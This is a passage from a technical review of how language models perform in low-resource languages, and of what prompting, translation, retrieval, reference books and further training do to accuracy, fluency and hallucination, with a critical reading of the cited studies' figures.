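Developers train language models on Wikipedia, so a model could learn bad Greenlandic from nonsense in a small edition. People could then use that model to write more articles, which would go into the next round of training. DW reports that some commentators call this a "doom spiral". Each step is plausible, but neither DW nor the committee gives evidence that any model has become worse at Greenlandic in this way.

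Bad web text can reappear in a model's output, as it did in the toxic Tamil translations that Guerreiro and colleagues studied. However, those translations don't show how much machine-translated Wikipedia text contributes to errors.

Tatariya and colleagues came closer to a direct test by training models on Wikipedia text before and after filtering. The models trained on filtered text mostly did as well or better, with the largest gains in the low-quality editions. This is good evidence that cleaning can help even when it leaves less training text. The filters targeted foreign scripts and duplicates. They caught some failed translations, including an Assamese article on Alexander Fleming that was mostly a copy of the English one, but they would have missed a unique article of nonsense in the right script. The gains therefore can't be credited to removing machine translation in particular.

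Filtering out machine-translated text would be difficult. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) describes detectors that often fail on subjects or translation systems missing from their training data, especially in low-resource languages, where translation quality varies widely. A filter that worked on news translated by one system might miss an encyclopedia article translated by another.

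Machine-translated text is not necessarily harmful, either. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a training collection made by translating good English web pages sentence by sentence into other languages, including Swahili and Welsh. The researchers hypothesize that imperfect translation preserves enough of the language patterns and meaning to help a model get started in a language with little text. This is much more plausible for Swahili, which translation systems handle fairly well, than for Greenlandic, where the committee found that they often produced nonsense.

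Researchers could measure the effect in Greenlandic by training two versions of a model, one with the machine-made articles and one without, and having Greenlandic speakers compare the models' writing. They would need old copies of the edition, including articles that the administrator has since deleted. Such copies may also remain in existing training collections despite the website's closure.

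## Trials of prompting, translation and retrieval

Most people who use a language model cannot change its training data, but they can change their prompts. They can write the instruction in another language, translate the question, or add documents, worked examples, a dictionary or a grammar book. These methods are inexpensive and work even when the model's weights are secret. They help only if the necessary knowledge is already in the model or in the added text.

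### The language of the instruction

A prompt for classifying an Urdu sentence contains an instruction, a list of labels and the sentence, and each can be in Urdu or English. Most instruction tuning is in English, so a model might follow an English instruction better even when the sentence is in Urdu. A fair test of this has to change the language of the instruction while keeping the sentence the same.

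*Better to Ask in English* (Dey, Tarannum and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Gemini Pro on natural language inference. With instructions written by native speakers, GPT-4's macro F1 was 86.8 in English, 72.0 in Hindi, 69.1 in Bangla and 64.8 in Urdu. But the test sentences apparently changed language along with the instructions, so the whole gap could come from GPT-4 handling the sentences less well in Hindi, Bangla and Urdu, whatever the language of the instructions.

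They used Google's translation service to translate each native speaker's instruction into the other three languages. With Gemini, the Urdu speaker's instruction gave the worst result in all four languages, 8 to 14 points below the alternatives. Since it did badly even in English, the problem was probably its content rather than the language it was written in.

In *A Fair Comparison without Translationese*, Enomoto, Kim and colleagues (2025) kept the text fixed. They used test sets originally written in languages such as German, Indonesian and Korean, and native speakers polished the instructions. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters and included a multilingual version of Llama 3. One task was to label reviews as positive or negative.

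| Macro F1, reviews | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B | Mistral Nemo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English labels, English instruction | 87.7 | 90.6 | 89.2 |
| English labels, target-language instruction | 77.6 | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Target-language labels, English instruction | 66.7 | 86.5 | 65.3 |
| Target-language labels and instruction | 70.1 | 89.5 | 65.5 |

Enomoto and colleagues conclude that the instruction should be in the same language as the labels. The table supports this, though some of the differences are tiny. The language of the labels matters more. For every model, using English for both the labels and the instruction beat using the target language for both, by as much as 24 points, so a developer who is free to choose should probably use English.

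English instructions also raised accuracy by 5 to 10 points when the models had to find an answer in a text. The models wrongly reported that a Spanish or Japanese text had no answer 74 times with target-language instructions and 9 times with English instructions. But English instructions led to more answers in the wrong language, 3–4% instead of about 2%. Target-language instructions were slightly better for replacing a word with a simpler synonym. The best choice can also depend on the model. In *How and Where to Translate?* (2025), translating any part of the prompt into Hindi or French made Llama 3.1 8B less accurate, while some of the same changes helped Qwen2.5 7B.

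These languages all have a fair amount of text. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) used instructions professionally translated into Lingala and Burmese, which have less, to ask models whether a text reported a human rights violation. Claude Sonnet 4 reached an F1 of 0.83, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.80 and DeepSeek-V3 0.78. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B scored below 0.60 and wrongly flagged more than 80% of the texts that contained no violation. Half of the texts reported a violation, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 0.67.

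Nemkova and colleagues attribute the stronger models' stability to alignment rather than size. Their comparison can't separate the two, because the weak models are also instruction-tuned and are far smaller than DeepSeek-V3. Because the texts were in Russian, Ukrainian or English, the study shows that some models can follow an instruction in Lingala, but not that they can classify a post written in Lingala.

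### Translating through English

A more thorough remedy is to translate the question into English, let the model answer in English and translate the answer back. The model then works in its best language, but each translation can introduce an error.

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *No One Fits All*, compared direct questions with translated ones on DeepSeek-V3.1, without worked examples.

| Global MMLU, correct (%) | Yoruba | Swahili | Sinhala | Bengali | Hindi | Chinese |
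|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 39.0 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 83.1 | 86.4 |
| Translated into English | 61.6 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 84.4 | 86.0 |
| Right by at least one route | 72.8 | 85.3 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 89.1 | 90.5 |

The gains are large in Yoruba, moderate in Swahili and Sinhala, and close to zero in Chinese. The bottom row can be used to calculate how many answers translation spoiled. In Yoruba, the model got 33.8% of the questions right only after translation (72.8 − 39.0) and 11.2% right only when asked directly (72.8 − 61.6). Translation therefore corrected about three answers for each one it spoiled, although some of the changes will have been lucky guesses. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to choose the better route for each question. It raised the Yoruba score to 63.7%, but needs both answers before it can choose.

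The study's average gain of 9.2 points is misleading because it falls to 4.9 without Korean, where the score jumped from 36.1% to 84.8%. Wu and colleagues suggest that Korean is severely underrepresented in the training data. That is hard to believe of a language with so much text. Its direct score was below Yoruba's, which looks more like a formatting or scoring failure.

The test also favours translation. Its questions were originally written in English, so translating them from Yoruba roughly restores the original, and a multiple-choice answer doesn't have to be translated back. The strongest models have little to gain from translation on this test because they already score nearly as high in Yoruba as in English.

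Translation can also help when models are given text to work from. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) reports a trial in which models checked claims against evidence. Machine translation into English raised a Llama model's accuracy from 17.9% to 50.5% for Romanian and from 24.7% to 64.2% for Greek. A Qwen model gained only 8 points for Romanian and 4 for Greek. Llama scored 80% on English material, so translation closed about half of the gap between its Romanian and English scores.

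#### What gets lost on the way

Persian has separate terms for the bowls that hold powdered sugar, sugar cubes and nabat, a crystallised sugar. In *PerCul* (2025), a test of Persian culture, the English translation turned all three into "sugar bowl". Suppose someone asks in Persian whether a nabat bowl needs a lid. The model receives a question about a sugar bowl and reasonably gives advice suited to powdered sugar rather than nabat. The program that translates the answer back must then pick one of the three Persian terms, with nothing in the English text to show which is correct.

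The researchers also examined questions that a model answered correctly in Persian but wrongly in English. In nearly 19% of these, the translation was correct but had lost a cultural nuance. Annotators for *MultiNRC* (2025), a reasoning test, could not reliably make English versions of riddles and wordplay.

Translation can also distort names. *Never the Number* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about business data, in which a general translation model could turn the name of a shop branch into a description of the branch. To prevent this, the system first finds the names and matches them against the company's own list, then translates only the rest of the question. This is a sensible safeguard wherever such a list exists.

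Translating from English into a low-resource language is usually harder than translating into English, as Azime and colleagues also found for African languages, so a correct English answer can become a wrong answer in Hausa. Showing the English answer alongside the translation would help users who read some English.

### When English doesn't have the answer either

Translation can't recover a fact that the model never learned. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 100 questions about population and health statistics. Native speakers wrote the questions in Nigerian Pidgin, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa and then translated them into English. The researchers asked the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

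When asked in English, the models averaged 20% on Nigerian statistics and 49–50% on British and American ones. In Yoruba, they averaged 11% and about 27%. A perfect translation from Yoruba into English could therefore add about 9 points on Nigerian statistics and 22 to 24 points on the others. Translation helps most with questions that the models answer well in English, which are often not the ones a Yoruba speaker needs answered.

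Afolabi and colleagues also kept the questions in the Nigerian languages but requested answers in English. Average accuracy changed by less than two points in every language. They conclude that a model that fails on a question in Yoruba lacks the relevant fact. This goes too far, because the same models got 20% right when the questions were in English, so they evidently contained some of the facts they had failed to give. The result shows that writing the answers in the Nigerian languages was not the obstacle, which is unsurprising because most of the answers are figures.

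The shortage is also specific to certain kinds of fact. Across 54 African countries, the best model tested answered 98% of English questions about politics and 96% about culture, but only 26% about statistics. 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers came from a single survey report, so supplying that report with the question could probably help more than translation.

### Supplying documents

With retrieval, a search program finds passages related to the question, and the model only has to read the answer from them. The method fails if no suitable document exists, if the search misses it, or if the model misreads it.

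A shortage of documents seriously limits retrieval on local subjects. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,064 questions about local culture in 11 languages, including Thai and Malay, written by native speakers from local sources. Without retrieval, the best of 21 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 67.9% correctly. Retrieval brought limited and uneven gains on the more obscure facts. Most of the 11 languages are larger ones, and documents are far scarcer in Fon or Tigrinya.

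One response is to search in more than one language. The system in *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) searches first in the user's language, then in a larger one, such as English, if it still lacks the information. But using an Amharic question to search English documents usually requires translating it. *Amharic-English Cross-Language Question Answering Using Statistical Machine Translation* (2026) warns that one mistranslated key term can severely damage the search, especially in a short question with a rare name. English passages can also cause the model to answer in English, as they did in the trials of language drift.

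#### When the passages do not contain the answer

A good system should admit when the search has failed. Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing When You Don't Know*, built a test of this called NoMIRACL, in 18 languages. Native speakers wrote questions and judged up to ten Wikipedia passages for each one. In one half of the test, at least one passage was relevant. In the other half, none was. The model had to reply either that the answer was present or "I don't know", which gives two rates:

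- hallucination rate = share of unanswerable questions for which the model says that the answer is present
- error rate = share of answerable questions for which the model says that it doesn't know

The model never has to state the answer, so "hallucination" here means wrongly answering yes rather than inventing a fact. The table shows results for Mistral 7B version 0.3, first with the instruction at the top of the prompt and then with it repeated at the end.

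| Hallucination rate / error rate (%) | Instruction once | Instruction repeated |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8 / 8.0 | 50.8 / 5.2 |
| Spanish | 17.2 / 28.0 | 35.2 / 12.4 |
| Bengali | 63.2 / 20.4 | 72.4 / 12.4 |
| Telugu | 74.0 / 17.6 | 78.4 / 14.0 |
| Swahili | 14.8 / 57.6 | 35.2 / 22.8 |
| Yoruba | 23.6 / 50.0 | 43.6 / 21.6 |
| Average of 18 languages | 40.0 / 25.5 | 55.9 / 10.3 |

Swahili has the lowest hallucination rate of the 18 languages when the instruction is given once, but also the highest error rate. The model output "I don't know" for most Swahili questions, whether or not the text provided contained the answer. Spanish has a similar hallucination rate but half the error rate, so the model could distinguish the two cases in Spanish.

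Thakur and colleagues suggest that low-resource languages have low hallucination rates because their small Wikipedias supply obviously irrelevant passages. That may contribute, but it doesn't explain why the model missed more than half of the answers that were present. They also cut each passage to 375 tokens, which removes more text in languages that need more tokens per word and may sometimes remove the answer. This is unlikely to be the main cause of the missed answers, because tokenizers often split Telugu and Bengali text heavily too, yet the error rates for those languages are much lower.

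A better measure is how much more often the model responds "yes" when the answer is present than when it is absent. With a single instruction, the difference is 49 points in English, 28 in Swahili, 26 in Yoruba and only 8 in Telugu. Repeating the instruction raises the difference to 42 points in Swahili and 35 in Yoruba, but the average over all 18 languages hardly changes. In most languages, then, repetition only makes the model respond "yes" more often. In Swahili and Yoruba it seems to help the model do the task, perhaps because an English instruction has little influence after ten long passages in another language.

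Asking for an explanation before the answer lowered the average hallucination rate from 40.0% to 30.3% but raised the average error rate from 25.5% to 33.8%. That trade-off may be worthwhile for medical questions but not for homework. All the models tested in NoMIRACL are now old. GPT-4 offered the best balance, with a hallucination rate of 35.5%, while Llama 2, Orca 2 and Aya-101 averaged more than 80%.

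### Worked examples

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question. The examples show the model the task and the form of an answer, and examples in the target language also supply some vocabulary. They must not also be test questions, but Trivedi and colleagues used an mpox example as both.

Adding more examples to a prompt does not always improve the results. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* uses four examples, citing earlier evidence that the benefit levels off after two to four. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) reports that extra examples sometimes made translations into Konkani or Tunisian Arabic worse, and that adding a translation into a related language did not consistently help. Without examples or a related-language translation, the output often drifted towards a larger neighbouring language, such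 as Marathi or Hindi instead of Konkani.

#### Which language the examples should be in

*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* also compares examples in up to 18 languages, on seven tasks and six models with at most 4 billion parameters. Examples in the language of the question were the best choice in about 24% of cases. That is more often than chance, since with between 7 and 18 languages to choose from, each would come first in 6–14% of cases.

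More surprisingly, the researchers claim that low-resource languages in non-Latin scripts are the best sources of examples and languages in which models do well are poor ones. The correlation between a language's results as a source of examples and as a target is −0.93. Much of this could be an artefact of how the researchers calculate the scores, because they rate a source language by the average result in every language except itself.

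Suppose the language of the examples makes no difference, and a model always scores 90 in English, 70 in Thai and 50 in Telugu. If each source language is rated by the model's average score in the other two languages, English gets 60, Thai 70 and Telugu 80. Telugu looks like the best source and English the worst, with a correlation of exactly −1 between source and target scores, even though only the target language affects the scores. The differences that the study reports between groups of source languages are also small, at most 0.18 standard deviations. The study gives little reason to translate examples into Telugu to improve answers in Swahili.

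#### Examples without human labels

Solved examples are often unavailable in low-resource languages. In *SSP*, Rathore, Deb and colleagues (2024) tried making them automatically. A smaller model, trained on labelled text in better-resourced languages, labels sentences in the target language, with some mistakes. A program then selects eight of these sentences to give GPT-4 as examples, choosing ones that resemble the sentence to be labelled, have high-confidence labels and together include every type of label.

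The task in the table is to mark the names in sentences from five African languages, with 100 test sentences in each.

| GPT-4 Turbo, F1 | Hausa | Igbo | Kinyarwanda | Luganda | Luo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from better-resourced languages | 64.7 | 80.8 | 64.6 | 71.0 | 53.3 | 66.9 |
| Target-language examples, automatic labels | 71.2 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 75.4 | 55.1 | 71.1 |
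| Target-language examples, human labels | 75.5 | 85.9 | 70.7 | 73.6 | 67.2 | 74.6 |
| Translation through English | 68.4 | 68.0 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 39.7 | 60.3 |

Automatic labels give a little over half the average gain of human labels. The gap is widest in Luo, at 12 points. The smaller model had an F1 of only 44.4 there, so it must have supplied many wrong labels. Choosing sentences at random gave an average of 63.2, which was worse than using examples from other languages. The method does not help every model, and it lowered the average of Llama 2 70B from 58.4 to 55.9.

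Translation through English scored lowest at marking names in text, although it helped a lot on Yoruba exam questions. The program has to mark the names in an English translation and then find them in the original sentence, so any name that the translation changes is likely to lower the score.

### Dictionaries and grammar books

When a model has had little training data in a language, a developer can put reference works on that language into the prompt. The best-known trial used Kalamang, a small language of Indonesia. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tanzer and colleagues gave models a grammar book and other materials and had them translate from English into Kalamang. The translations scored 45.8 on chrF, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference.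 A linguist given the same task scored 57.0. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, later reached 59.1.

The model appeared to have learned a language from its grammar book. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested this interpretation by separating the book's translated words and example sentences from its explanations of grammar. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored its translations with chrF++, which counts matching words as well as matching character sequences. They repeated the trial with a grammar of Guarani, which the model already knew to some extent.

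| chrF++ | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English | English to Guarani |
|---|---|---|---|
| No materials | 11.0 | 12.7 | 26.6 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 22.2 |
| Only the translated examples | 30.8 | 34.7 | 25.8 |
| Only the explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 | 19.3 |
| Five matching examples per word | 38.9 | 33.4 | 29.2 |

Most of the benefit comes from the examples, although they make up less than a fifth of the Kalamang book. For translation into Kalamang, prompting with the whole book scores 3.6 points higher than prompting with the examples alone. Aycock and colleagues found that they could predict the scores from the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, so the extra text probably helped by containing more of those words. For Guarani, translations were worse with the whole book than with no materials.

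The method in the bottom row is the most useful for a developer. For each word in the sentence, a program looks up five example sentences with similar wording. For Kalamang, this takes about 800 tokens on average, compared with nearly 100,000 for the book, and it gives the best score in two of the three columns. Explanations helped with another task. When the model had to tell correct Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, adding a list of the language's grammatical features to the examples gave the best overall results.

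Other trials had mostly similar results. According to Shaw and colleagues, a follow-up study with GPT-4 Turbo in 16 languages found that a dictionary and example sentences worked better than the full grammar book in all but three cases. The review *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes that study's translations into English from languages such as Chuvash and Dogri as almost usable, with chrF++ scores of 25 to 55.

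#### Kanuri, with speakers as judges

Kalamang may have been an easy case, because Tanzer and colleagues tested only 50 short, simple sentences in each direction. Shaw and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 in Kanuri, which has nearly 10 million speakers. They wrote the kind of sentences aid workers need and put the glossary entries for the specialist terms in the prompt. The chrF score was 16.0 without materials, 23.4 with a dictionary and the whole grammar, and 24.3 with the dictionary and only the example sentences. The same model scored 58.2 in Kalamang.

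Kanuri speakers then translated the translations back into English, and an English speaker chose whether the machine's version or a native speaker's was closer to the original. The published accuracy is 35%, but 100% on this scale means that the judge chose the machine's version half the time, so the judge preferred it in about 18% of pairs. When Kanuri speakers compared the sentences for fluency, they preferred the machine's in only 3–4% of pairs.

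Some of the failed translations were complete inventions. One sentence advised people to stay away from anyone shouting loudly in a public place, but GPT-4.1 translated it as saying that whoever keeps investigating where meetings take place should always be informed. Even with the dictionary and example sentences, GPT-4.1 produced the kind of fluent nonsense that GPT-5.4 produced from Kanuri without them.

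A linguist who did not know Kanuri used the same grammar book and dictionary to translate general sentences, and did about as well as GPT-4.1. The materials may therefore be part of the limit, since a grammar describes how a language works without showing how people would phrase most things. More recent projects use such books in training. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) describes extracting sentences, dictionary entries and rules from them to generate training data, and *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) describes training models to make better use of such materials in a prompt.

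## Trials of further training in the target language

Further training changes the model's parameters, whereas a dictionary or grammar book leaves them unchanged and has to be included in the prompt with every request. Continued pretraining on plain text in the target language can add vocabulary, grammar and local facts. Instruction tuning in the language can make the model follow requests more reliably, and preference training mostly affects which of its possible answers the model gives.

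### More text in the language

In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining several open models on about 26 billion tokens. Most of this was text in 20 African languages. The rest was English, French, Portuguese and Arabic text, computer code, mathematics and a small amount of machine-translated text. They tested the models before and after on the seven tasks of AfroBench-Lite, giving five worked examples with each question (eight for maths).

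| Average score | African languages, before → after | English and French, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 → 63.6 | 80.0 → 77.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 → 59.1 | 76.0 → 74.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 → 58.8 | 71.7 → 67.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 → 49.4 | 61.5 → 55.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 → 47.9 | 54.3 → 51.1 |

Every model improved in the African languages and lost a little in English and French. After the further training, the models ranked in the same order in the African languages as they originally had in English and French, although Gemma 3 12B had started well ahead in the African languages. Five models is a small sample, but the pattern fits the idea that much of a model's ability in a low-resource language comes from transfer. Training on the new text seems to give the model access to abilities it already had.

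The gains were uneven across tasks. Translation and intent classification account for about two thirds of Llama's rise, while its score on AfriMMLU, a test of exam-style knowledge, rose only from 32 to 37. The gains were also mostly limited to the languages in the training text. After training on the 20 languages, a small Qwen 3.5 model's score in five other languages, including Ewe and Wolof, went from 32.3 to 32.0. When Yu and colleagues added text in 30 more languages, including these five, that score rose to 48.6 and scores in the original 20 did not fall.

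Further training on web text alone raised Gemma 3 12B's translation score from 52.5 to 65.8 but slightly lowered its scores in maths and knowledge. Adding code, mathematics and translated pages to the mix raised the maths score from 24.1 to 30.9. Yu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the translated pages, but there is little evidence for this. In the 4B model, where they tested the types of data separately, adding translated pages to the code and maths changed each of the four scores by less than one point and lowered two of them.

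*Lugha-Llama* (2025), by Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues, makes a better case for translated text. They used GPT-4o to translate educational English web pages into Swahili, and the translations made up 40% of the text in a short training run. Llama 3.1 8B then answered 46.0% of the Swahili AfriMMLU questions correctly, compared with 42.6% when English pages made up the same share and 41.0% when it was trained only on ordinary Swahili text. Differences of a few points on a test this size could partly be due to chance.

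### Why Lugha-Llama scores 21

Buzaaba and colleagues' main model, Lugha-Llama, is Llama 3.1 8B with continued pretraining on 10 billion tokens, mostly in African languages. In their tests with worked examples, its average AfriMMLU score rose from 30.6% to 35.4% in the 11 African languages it had trained on, but did not rise in five others. However, Azime and colleagues report that Lugha-Llama averages only 21.0 in African languages on AfroBench-Lite, about half the score of Gemma 2 9B, a general model of similar size.

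But Lugha-Llama has had no instruction tuning. Yu and colleagues tested it too, with worked examples, and got very different results.

| Lugha-Llama 8B | Guessing | Azime, English | Azime, African | Yu, African, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 2.5 | 16.7 | 4.1 | 62.3 |
| Topic | 14 | 43.6 | 34.1 | 75.8 |
| Reading | 25 | 22.4 | 23.0 | 47.9 |
| MMLU | 25 | 31.8 | 25.2 | 37.0 |
| Inference | 33 | 46.8 | 36.7 | 39.2 |

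The two evaluations cover different sets of languages, and three of the 14 in Azime and colleagues' set were not in Lugha-Llama's training text. Their absence cannot explain the intent scores, because the model's average would have been about 49 even if it had scored zero in those three languages and 62.3 in the other 11.

Lugha-Llama scored 65.4% on the English version of AfriMMLU in Buzaaba and colleagues' tests but only 31.8% in Azime and colleagues' table. The model was the same, so the gap must come from how it was tested. Azime and colleagues' prompts probably contained no worked examples, and a model without instruction tuning depends heavily on them.

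A prompt might ask for the intent of the Hausa message "Please freeze my account" and list 40 labels. A model that has only learned to continue text may write another customer message, even if it understood the Hausa, because on web pages one message often follows another. If the prompt first shows five messages with their labels, a label becomes the most natural continuation. The score of 21.0 therefore mostly reflects missing instruction tuning and is weak evidence of how much a model can learn from African-language text.

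Neither of these studies counted invented facts. Most of their tests are multiple-choice or compare a translation with a reference, so it remains unknown whether the extra training text makes a model invent fewer facts when it answers freely in Hausa.

### Teaching the model to follow requests

Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) studied instruction tuning for Basque, which has about a thousandth as much text as English in Common Crawl. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* compared 18 versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The versions differed in their starting model and in which of three kinds of training data they used: 3.5 billion tokens of Basque text, a million English instructions with replies, and Basque translations of those instructions and replies. About 1,680 Basque speakers then wrote prompts and chose between pairs of answers nearly 13,000 times.

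| | Basque benchmarks (%) | Speakers' preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B, unchanged | 50.8 | 722 |
| + Basque text, English instructions | 62.3 | 1038 |
| + Basque text, Basque instructions | 61.5 | 1050 |
| + Basque text, both kinds of instructions | 62.4 | 1050 |
| 70B version, Basque text, English instructions | 77.5 | 1141 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 81.5 | 1188 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 85.5 | 1153 |

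On the usual scale for such scores, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. If this study uses that scale, speakers would prefer the best 8B version to the unchanged model in about 87% of comparisons.

Training on Basque text made the largest difference, but it was not enough on its own. When Sainz and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama on Basque text with no instructions, speakers rated it nearly 100 points lower than the versions trained with instructions. The model had evidently become less likely to follow requests. Its benchmark scores were still almost as good as those of the other versions, because the benchmarks supplied worked examples and mostly scored the answer options by the probability the model gave them.

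The language of the instructions made little difference. Sainz and colleagues recommend using both languages, but the three versions' preference scores are within the margin of error of one another. The starting model already followed requests in English, so the English instructions probably just preserved that ability while the model learned Basque. Starting from the instruction-tuned Llama also worked better than starting from the untuned one and teaching it Basque and instruction-following at once. Scores in English and Spanish fell, but they fell least with Basque text and English instructions.

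Tuning in English seems to transfer facts to other languages much less well. *CCL-XCoT*, which counts answers free of hallucination, reports that ordinary instruction tuning on specialist English material did not transfer well to answers in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Its method trains the model to form similar representations of sentences that have the same meaning in different languages, and has it reason in a better-resourced language before answering. In Tamil, this beat a method based on translated training data by over 29% with Llama 3.1 and over 32% with Gemma.

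Fine-tuning can also fix one problem and cause another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of Greek, a Qwen model switched languages 16.4 times per 100 sentences before fine-tuning, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS did so 9.7 times, but neither switched at all afterwards. The only real loss was that the tuned models followed the required answer format less well, which would show up in a classification test as more invalid labels. GPT-OSS also showed an apparent loss because a software bug put a stray marker in front of correct answers, but the result was a gain once the researchers fixed the bug.

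### What translated answers do to a model

Few small languages have training instructions written by their own speakers, so developers usually translate English ones. In the Basque study, Llama generated the English instructions and a Basque version of Llama translated them. Speakers gave the language quality of the resulting answers similar scores whether the model was trained on English instructions (1036), translated ones (1034) or both (1038).

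Norwegian speakers noticed a difference between two versions of a model trained by Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*. Both versions started from a model with extensive pretraining in Norwegian and a short round of tuning on 1,000 English conversations, and their further training used an instruction dataset that people had written in English. One version learned to imitate machine translations of the human replies. The other wrote eight answers to each translated prompt, a judge model graded them, and training made the higher-graded answers more probable. Because this second version never imitated a translation, it could keep the Norwegian it had learned from native text.

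Five native speakers compared the fluency of answers to 100 prompts. The version that learned from its own answers won 67.5% of its comparisons with the version trained on translations, counting a tie as half a win. The speakers judged about a third of these pairs equally fluent, so training on translations had not ruined the other version, but it did lead to occasional phrases that sounded translated.

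Models trained on worse translations were less fluent. Samuel and colleagues repeated the imitation training with five translation systems and scored the results with a program that agreed with the speakers' clear preferences 85.5% of the time. Fluency was 85.7% with the best system (72.7 billion parameters), 75.5% with NLLB-200 and 68.2% with a small older system. Training the model on its own answers gave 92.2%. Translation into Norwegian is good compared with translation into Kanuri or Dinka, where systems invent whole sentences. Imitating those would probably teach a model much worse faults than odd phrasing, but these tests measured only fluency, not how many false statements a model learns from bad translations.

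The judge had to understand Norwegian but did not have to write it well. All eight judges scored at least 86% on a Norwegian reading test, and their fluency had almost no correlation (0.07) with that of the models they trained. For many African languages, a judge that understands the language this well may not exist. The training also removed a side effect of the English conversations, which had made the model more likely to reply in English.

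None of these trials includes instructions that speakers wrote in the target language, though Sainz and colleagues plan to test such instructions. Until someone does, there is no direct measure of how much is lost by translating instructions instead.

### Rewarding answers that are true

Preference training can reduce hallucination if the preferred answers are the accurate ones. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) had ALMA-7B-R, a translation model based on Llama 2, translate millions of English sentences into Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese. They used BLASER, the program that did well at detecting hallucinations in low-resource translation, to flag the worst translations. For each flagged translation, they had the model produce alternatives, picked the one closest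 in meaning to the source, and trained the model to prefer it to the flagged one.

The hallucination rate (the share of translations the program flagged) fell by an average of 96% in these five languages and by 89% in three that the new training had not included. The rates were already very low before the new training, at 0.08% in Icelandic (388 of about 500,000 test translations) and 0.46% in Chinese. A 96% reduction would leave about 16 flagged translations in Icelandic.

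The same program selected the training examples and later counted the errors, so the model may partly have learned to produce translations that the program does not flag, whether or not they are correct. Native speakers checked samples of the flagged translations in Chinese and German and found serious errors in 97% and 87% of them, respectively, but the researchers set the threshold for Icelandic without such a check.

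The method also needs a good answer to prefer. For 98% of the flagged Icelandic translations in the training data, Tang and colleagues found an alternative that the same program did not flag, so the model could nearly always translate the sentences it had got wrong. A model that is very poor at Kanuri may produce 40 translations, none of them correct. Preference training could not teach such a model to translate, though it could still teach it to decline.

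Preference training can increase hallucination if it rewards something other than truth. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), which is not about low-resource languages, reports that standard preference training raised the hallucination rate of Qwen2 7B from 18.2% to 23.8% and of Gemma 2 9B from 7.2% to 9.2%. The standard training rewarded fluent, confident replies whether or not they were correct. A version that took factual accuracy into account lowered the rate of Llama 3 8B from 29.0% to 15.4%. The risk is probably greater in low-resource languages, where model judges can fail to detect invented content, as GPT-5.2 did in the Bangla summaries.

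### Teaching facts the model does not know

Experiments in English suggest that fine-tuning a model on questions and answers about facts it lacks can make it less reliable about facts it already knew. This may be a risk for developers who use fine-tuning to add missing local knowledge, such as Nigerian health statistics.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first worked out which facts Google's PaLM 2-S knew. They put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples and sampled many answers. If none was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. Its accuracy fitted a simple formula:

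accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all training facts)

With a training set of half known and half unknown facts, a model that had learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones would score about 40.6%. Learning the unknown facts too would lower its score to about 36.4%. In practice, the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping training early avoided most of the harm, as did removing the unknown facts from the training set. In the extreme case, a model was trained only on unknown facts for 50 passes through the data. Its accuracy on facts that the original model had answered consistently fell to 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early.

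Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect with newer open models. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned 8,000 new facts. When they also penalised the model for moving away from the answer probabilities it had early in training, accuracy fell by only about two points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

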